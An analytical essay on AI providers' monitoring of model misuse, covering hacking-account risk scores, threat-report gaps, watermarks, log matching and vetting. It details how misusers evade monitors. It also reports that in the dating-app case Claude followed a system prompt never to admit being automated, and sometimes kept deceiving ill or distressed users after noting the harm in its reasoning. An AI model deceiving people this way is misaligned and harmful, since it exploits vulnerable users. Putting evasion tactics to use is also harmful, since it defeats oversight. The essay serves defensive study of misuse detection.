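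The investigators summarised each account's activity, extracted the hacking techniques from the summaries and recorded 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added these three components instead of multiplying them, so that an account that built working malware would still score highly even if nobody had found a victim.

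The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. The typical account used 16, and the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Technical skill was about as weakly correlated with the score, at 0.28. Whether someone used the chat interface, the API or Claude Code also made no clear difference. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its AI agent carried out successive stages of the attack instead of just writing tools for it.

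Lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to others, was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most people asked for help preparing an attack, and the riskiest were more likely to ask for help inside a network they had already entered. But a detector that flagged only lateral movement would have found 6.5% of the whole group.

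This result may partly come from how the researchers built the score. Harm is one of its three components, and someone moving through a victim's network has usually done more harm already. Guru and colleagues left out technical skill to check whether it was driving the results, and the order of the accounts hardly changed. A similar test without the harm component would be more informative about lateral movement.

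In response, Anthropic updated its classifiers and expanded its activation probes to cover techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing signals for agents that carry out several steps or choose their next target without a person. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests in real time, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft. It uses an approval programme for security professionals to handle riskier requests that defenders might also make.

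The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone could produce a rise of that size. Suppose that the same 1,000 people misuse a model in each half-year, 300 of them are high-risk, and nobody changes their behavior. If a monitor catches 30% of each group, it finds 90 high-risk people and 210 others, so 30% of its cases are high-risk. If an update raises its recall for the high-risk group to 80%, it finds 240 of them and the same 210 others, so 53% of its cases are high-risk.

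The real increase may still reflect a change in attackers. Guru and colleagues also saw more requests for finding accounts inside a network and fewer for developing tools, which fits their explanation, but the same detection updates could have affected those counts. Attacks on cloud systems were fairly rare in the data, perhaps because attackers seldom ask Claude for help with them or because Anthropic seldom notices when they do.

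### The misuse that nobody reports

An operation appears in a threat report only if the provider notices it, investigates it and chooses to publish it. Each step changes the mix of cases. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A routine fraud that cost 10,000 people a small amount each would be unlikely to be published, even if such frauds were far more common than espionage.

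Noisy operations are also easier to find. According to Markovic, Google's analysts think current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces, but they expect future ones to be stealthier. If that happens, the number of published cases could fall while the number of attacks rises.

An outsider can't calculate a provider's recall from threat reports, because they cover only some of the cases the provider found and don't include how many it missed. If the 832 accounts had been all that Anthropic found, its recall would be 89% with 100 others missed and about 1% with 80,000 missed, and the study could read the same in both cases.

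Attribution usually rests on records that only the provider can see. News articles about a threat report mostly repeat its findings, so five articles may all rely on one company's evidence. Some cases have more than one source. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group that attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, and Microsoft published its own account of the same method in July 2026. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, an Android program that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone, and Google later examined it. Several companies can study the same malware, but only Anthropic and the senders have access to Alibaba's alleged conversations with Claude.

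### What providers would have to disclose

Providers could start by publishing when each operation first used their model, when the first alert came, what triggered it, and when the ban followed. Outsiders could then work out how long detected misuse lasts, which signals work fastest, and how many cases began with an outside tip. Providers could release these figures as totals so that attackers would not learn which of their own mistakes had exposed them.

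It would also help to know how many accounts the provider screened, flagged, reviewed and banned, and how many bans it reversed on appeal. Readers could then calculate how often alerts lead to a ban, but not how often bans are right, because some innocent customers never appeal. Anthropic has published a partial count of this kind for biology. It searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the period was fixed, the count is more useful than a list of chosen cases, but it leaves out institutions that Anthropic failed to recognise.

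Missed misuse is harder to measure. A provider could have people review a random sample of unflagged accounts, but the sample would need to be huge. At the hypothetical provider with 100 misuse cases among 10 million accounts, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Finding none would show only, with 95% confidence, that there are fewer than about 3,000 cases in the full 10 million. The provider could get a better estimate by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting for the oversampling.

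Planted tests avoid the problem that real misuse is rare. Outside testers could open accounts in the ordinary way, act out a known number of fraud or hacking campaigns against targets they control, and publish the share that the provider caught. This would measure recall, but only for the kinds of campaign they tried.

A provider could also estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing its own detections with outside reports. Suppose its monitors find 200 operations in a year, and victims, police and other companies report 50, of which the monitors also found 20, or 40%. If the monitors find the same share of all operations, the total is about 500, and 270 of these are on neither list. The provider would have to record which operations its monitors had flagged before the outside report arrived, because investigators find much more once they know what to look for. The estimated total would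 probably still be too low, because conspicuous operations are more likely to be both flagged and reported, and others can be missed entirely.

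## When every request and answer looks legitimate

Most of the operations in published threat reports gave themselves away by how they got access to the model or by what they told it. A business that cheats its clients out of their savings could avoid both mistakes if its staff used one ordinary account, asked for polite messages in five languages and never mentioned the fraud. Some argue that no provider could catch such a customer, however good its monitoring.

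### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. The customer's access record is normal.
2. The text breaks no rule on its face.
3. The harm lies in what the customer does with the answers later.
4. The provider does not see that later use.
5. Therefore, no signal separates this customer from one doing legitimate work.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains an early version of this argument. One of its examples is a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text looks like an ordinary email, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all. Similarly, propagandists can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the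 misleading context themselves.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the essay's points but objects to blanket statements, because some safeguards work best inside the model. The premises also fail more often than the phishing example suggests.

A normal access record is hard to maintain at scale. People who want thousands of accounts, or who live where the provider offers no service, usually use proxies and resellers, which leave traces. A registered company that pays with its own card and needs only one account can avoid leaving those traces.

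Some text breaks the rules however the customer uses it. The AI Snake Oil essay makes an exception for child sexual abuse material, and a plain request for ransomware is easy enough to recognise. More often, people reveal misuse in an otherwise innocent-looking record by telling the model things it didn't need to know. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted men in Indonesia. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others had it write daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take at the end.

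A Russian procurement manager made a similar mistake with Claude. The manager asked for suppliers, price enquiries and tender documents, requests that Anthropic describes as individually mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings explaining to a director how the orders would get round European trade controls. Without those briefings, a reviewer would have seen little except ordinary purchasing paperwork.

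The harm can also happen during the session rather than later. If a model working as an agent breaks into a network, for example, the log contains the commands it used in the attack. This section's premise fits letters, translations, research plans and orders for parts much better.

Providers usually don't see what happens to an answer after they send it, unless it ends up somewhere public. For the Cambodian scam operation that WhatsApp reported, OpenAI estimated that the scammers had contacted hundreds of targets, and it found references to victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI had these figures only because the scammers discussed their results with ChatGPT, and it could not verify the losses.

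The conclusion follows only if every premise holds for the customer's whole history, because one careless request can expose misuse that stayed hidden for a year. Some kinds of misuse can meet this condition. An established business can write soothing letters to clients it is cheating. A buyer can collect quotes for parts without mentioning the missile they are for, and a laboratory can present weapons research as vaccine research. A manipulative partner can ask for help making a message sound kinder. All of these must stay at modest volume, which rules out copying a model through millions of requests.

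### The fake dating apps

The text of an operation that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 came close to looking legitimate, but its access to Claude did not. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

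That is at most 94 messages per person on average, or about seven a day, which is modest for two people who like each other. The apps limited how many messages a user could send and charged in-app coins for more, so users were paying to get to know people who did not exist.

The studio also paid real people for each message and video call, and mixed their profiles in with the AI ones. These workers did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera or following a user on social media, so that a suspicious user could find some evidence that the app was genuine.

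The system prompt instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. To Anthropic, it looked like the prompt of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, in which people knowingly chat with an AI character. The developer of such an app may also want its characters to stay in role, and a text-only character needs an excuse for not appearing on video. The prompt worked in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled.

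Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange. This was not quite a case of later harm, since the person being deceived was typing to Claude at the time, but Claude did not know what the advertising had promised. The third premise is therefore more accurate if it says that the harm depends on facts outside the exchange, whether or not they come later.

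Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and the studio used many throwaway organisations to keep its access. Anthropic often catches accounts like these through general checks for account abuse, which work the same whatever the accounts are used to write. Anthropic does not say which of these two signals came first in this case.

The other clue was in the model's written reasoning, which a monitor that checked only the answers would have missed. In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning before it answered, then continued in character. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

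A rare clue like that is more useful when there are many messages. If a note about harm had appeared in Claude's reasoning once in every 10,000 messages (an invented rate), 2.36 million messages would have produced 236 notes. Across 500 accounts, that averages less than one note per account, so the provider would have had to link the accounts to see a pattern. It would also have had to compare the notes with those from honest companion apps, which also have lonely and ill users.

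The users' messages might have helped in the same way. People who know they are chatting with software sometimes mention it. If hardly anyone mentioned it in 2.36 million messages, and many suggested meeting in person, a reviewer would have good reason to look at the app's advertising. Anthropic does not report making this comparison.

No company had the whole picture:

| Who | What they could see |
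|---|---|
| Anthropic | The AI characters' conversations and system prompt |
| The provider of a small model | Suggested replies for the paid workers, scores for how attractive faces were, checks on photos and voices |
| The provider of an image-editing model | Requests for profile pictures |
| Apple and Google | Apps designed to hide their payment arrangements during store review |
| Users | The advertising, the profiles and the charges |

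The image company would have seen someone making portraits, which looks harmless. In 2025, OpenAI caught a probable Russian operation that split its work in a similar way. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make elsewhere.

Anthropic filled in much of the table. It had seen developer documentation describing an interface that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so its programmers may have revealed the scheme, which wasn't visible in its characters' chats.

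### Two customers with the same record

Suppose two developers, Vera and Tom, each run a small companion app. Each has a registered company, pays with a card in their own name and doesn't use a proxy, and each app handles about 300 messages a day. Both use the same system prompt, which has the model play Sophie, a 29-year-old nurse who likes hiking. Tom's app tells its users that Sophie is an AI, while Vera's tells its users that she is a real member. Vera wrote her app without AI help, and the two apps' users happen to send the same messages.

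A monitor is a rule, f, that takes a customer's record, r, and returns a verdict, f(r). If the two records are the same, the verdicts must be too:

if r(Vera) = r(Tom), then f(r(Vera)) = f(r(Tom))

The provider can flag both developers or neither. If the monitor is randomized, it flags each with the same probability. A better classifier doesn't help, because it is just a different f. An activation probe doesn't help either, because the model computes its activations from the text, and the text contains nothing about what Vera told her users.

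Real records always differ in details such as names and card numbers. The reasoning still applies if those details are equally common among honest and dishonest customers, because they then have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Suppose 1,000 customers have records like these and 10 of them deceive their users:

| What the provider does | Deceivers flagged | Honest customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone | 10 | 990 |
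| Flags one in five at random | 2 | 198 |
| Flags no one | 0 | 0 |

About 1% of any flags the provider raises will be right, which is the base rate for this group, and more computing power would not change that.

The provider can still apply one rule to everyone. A model has no way to check whether the person in a requested intimate image agreed to it, so many developers block all nude images. The AI Snake Oil essay considers that tradeoff worthwhile, but finds refusing to write any emails hard to justify. A provider that thought fake dating was common enough could ban lifelike companions, and Tom would lose his business along with Vera.

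The provider could also try to make the two records differ. For example, it could have the model tell the user at the start of each conversation that Sophie is an AI. Tom would leave the notice in, but Vera's software could delete it before the user saw it, and the provider's log would again be the same for both.

Few real pairs match this closely, and each further request gives the dishonest customer another chance to make a revealing mistake. Vera's case shows only that some misusers could avoid detection, and nobody knows how many do.

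### What the mathematics of filtering adds

Two theoretical results might seem to prove this more rigorously. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that can encode its answers on request and a user who may know a code that the filter doesn't. It shows that a filter judging answers only by their meaning must then allow either everything or nothing. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone could build a model whose harmful prompts look harmless to any filter much faster than the model, and another whose harmful answers look harmless to any efficient filter. Its proofs assume that there are puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computing.

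Both results concern harmful content hidden inside innocent-looking text. Vera's messages contain no hidden content, so decoding them would not expose her. In that respect, her case is harder for a monitor than the ones in the proofs.

The proofs also cover less than they seem to. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result on coded answers does not cover checks that read the prompt and answer together, or checks that read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues use specially built models whose behaviour they describe as contrived, and they consider only filters outside the model. Neither paper measures how often filters fail in practice.

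One part of Ball and colleagues' work does apply to Vera. In their result on answers, neither the model nor the filter can consult the final judge of harm, which they suggest interpreting as the environment. They conclude that in some situations, the only way to find out how harmful an action is would be to carry it out. Instead of waiting for the damage, a provider can sometimes learn from damage someone else has already suffered.

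### Reports from victims and other platforms

A victim can supply the fact missing from the provider's records. Suppose that 20% of the 10 deceivers and 0.1% of the 990 honest developers attract a complaint that names their app. The provider would receive about three complaints, two of them justified. A complaint would raise the chance that an app is deceptive from 1% to about 67%, but eight deceivers would attract no complaint.

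Victims may never complain, because many don't know anything is wrong. The dating studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Victims who do complain rarely know which company's model wrote the messages, so their reports may go to the police or a bank and never reach the provider.

Public warnings can help investigators when the requests themselves look legitimate. OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers who posed as law firms and offered to recover money lost in earlier scams. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for "American English", and a translation agency might make the same requests. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public alerts. Investigators can search for the names and websites in such alerts, though OpenAI does not say whether it found the accounts this way.

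Someone has to check each complaint, since a competitor or an angry former employee can make one up. The victim may have to hand over intimate messages or bank statements. Asking for only the app's name and a few lines of text would reduce the intrusion but would make false complaints easier to write.

Other platforms can notice things that no single victim would. A messaging service can see a new account writing to hundreds of strangers, even if it can't read the messages. Besides WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian scammers, OpenAI received a tip from Meta, WhatsApp's owner, that led it to a ChatGPT user writing articles about African politics. News sites published many of the articles under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist.

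Information can also flow the other way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts connected to a romance scam and told other companies what it had found. Meta then investigated and indicated where the scam appeared to come from.

Tips work best against people who approach strangers in large numbers. A business that cheats its existing clients writes to people who expect to hear from it, so its email provider may see nothing odd. Tips also require investigators at both companies and disclose personal information about people who have not been convicted of anything and probably don't know about the tips.

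The platform that delivers a message can sometimes stop the harm without involving the AI provider. The AI Snake Oil essay recommends email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. The essay acknowledges that this puts much of the burden on everyone else. These defenses also wouldn't protect a client who trusts a letter from a real financial adviser and follows its advice.

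### Matching found text to the logs

If a victim hands over a message, the provider can search its stored answers for the same words. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes an ideal version of this search, in which the provider keeps a ledger, a permanent log of every prompt and response, and can check any text against it. A match would lead investigators to the account that produced the message.

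OpenAI has matched social media posts to a batch of ChatGPT comments, so the method works in practice. But it requires the provider to still have the text. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would find nothing if a victim came forward after three months, and one with zero data retention may have no answer to match even on the first day.

Small edits can also defeat a simple search. In the case of the invented scholar, a news site in Ghana published an article from which someone had removed all the long dashes, leaving a garbled sentence. A hash of the whole article would no longer have matched the original, though hashes of short overlapping passages mostly would have. Translating the article would change all of these hashes.

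A short message like "Good morning, did you sleep well?" might match thousands of accounts, nearly all of them innocent, while a long message that mentions an invented investment fund could match only one.

Privacy is a serious objection to a complete ledger, which would hold everyone's text, including that of customers who now rely on zero data retention. A government could also search it to find out who wrote an anonymous leaflet. A provider could insist on a court order and search only for passages from the reported message, but the ledger could still be stolen, or the rules could change.

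### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to text as the model writes it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes schemes that slightly change the model's word probabilities so that software can later search for the pattern. The EU's AI Act provides for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, with some technical limits, and watermarks are one way to mark it.

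In a simple watermarking scheme, a secret rule divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. Suppose that ordinary text takes 50% of its tokens from the favoured half and marked text takes 70%. On average, 200 tokens of marked text would contain 140 favoured tokens, compared with 100 in ordinary text. An ordinary text of that length would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million times.

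A watermarked message of 20 tokens would contain 14 favoured tokens on average, compared with 10 in ordinary text. But ordinary text contains 14 or more about 6% of the time, so the software could easily flag a human writer's message as AI-generated. A user who had saved fifty such messages from one dating profile could test them together and get a much more reliable result.

A watermark showing that an AI wrote the messages would have been damning for the dating apps, because the studio had promised its users real people. In most cases of misuse, though, a watermark doesn't distinguish harmful text from legitimate text. Vera's messages and Tom's would have the same watermark, as would a phishing email and a newsletter. A client who learned that an AI had written a letter from a financial adviser would still not know that the adviser was a thief.

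A basic watermark identifies the provider's model but not the customer. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) deals with the related problem of testing whether a particular model wrote a text. This can help establish who was responsible, but it doesn't identify the customer either. The provider could give every customer a different watermark, but then it could also identify the customer behind any honest text, including a whistleblower's letter.

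The drawbacks of watermarking for the provider are probably smaller than the gaps in its coverage. Watermarks require the cooperation of whoever runs the model, so a criminal with a private copy of an open-weight model can leave them out. Rewriting the text also weakens them. Schemes that record a text's origin have similar gaps in coverage. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) finds that few companies use them and that platforms don't share a common system. Detectors that guess from writing style don't need a watermark, but they produce false positives.

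### Sharing between providers

AI companies could also share information with each other. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov gives the example of someone who writes a manipulative script with one tool, clones a trusted person's voice with another, and makes false evidence with a third, so no company sees the whole scheme. Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights the sexual exploitation of children online. Its Lantern programme lets technology companies warn each other about people and accounts involved in this abuse.

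Companies in Lantern have shared more than two million signals, which have supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions. These totals show that companies can cooperate on a large scale, but not how many abusers the programme has stopped, since one person may account for many signals and several bans. Cooperation is also unusually easy on child abuse because hardly anyone disputes that companies should act on it, whereas two companies might disagree about whether a lifelike companion app is a fraud.

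A company has to suspect misuse before it can share this kind of warning. Anthropic told the other AI companies about the dating apps after it had worked out what the studio was doing. A company that saw only portraits would have had no reason to warn anyone. Companies could find more schemes by pooling all their records, but this would show their customers' private text to competitors in order to find a few criminals.

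As a compromise, companies could share hashed email addresses or card numbers and send the text only when there is other evidence of harm. This would miss a customer who uses a separate card for each company. It would also flag the many honest people who use several AI services. And if companies acted on each other's warnings without checking them, a mistaken ban at one could cut a business off from all of them within hours.

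### Checking customers instead of messages

A provider that can't tell good requests from bad ones can be more selective about who may send them. Anthropic said that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Knowing which institution is involved can help in deciding whether to investigate a request. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about genetically altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. Such research might lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic decided to investigate further partly because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians.

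Verification reduces misuse without detecting it. Suppose a provider vets the 1,000 companion-app developers and turns away 8 of the 10 deceivers, but also 99 of the 990 honest developers. That leaves 2 deceivers among 893 customers, so the base rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but the provider still can't tell which two they are.

Those 99 would probably not be a random selection, because a university can produce letters and licences more easily than an amateur scientist or a company founded last week. Vetting also takes staff time, and it requires people to give a company their identity documents and sometimes a description of unpublished research. Journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to refuse.

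Criminals can get around identity checks with false documents and stolen cards. Anthropic found that the chikungunya request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

Even accurate documents don't show what a customer intends. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A provider could have checked their passports, telephoned their laboratory and asked each of them what the work was for, and most would have given a wrong answer in good faith.

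The business that cheats its clients would also pass an identity check, because it is the company it claims to be. A more useful check would look at what the company does. The provider could ask for its licence to give financial advice, contact the regulator and look for complaints from clients. For Vera, spending ten minutes on her app's sign-up page might be enough. But a provider could hardly investigate every customer that wants help writing letters this way, and clients would not have complained about a fraud they hadn't noticed.
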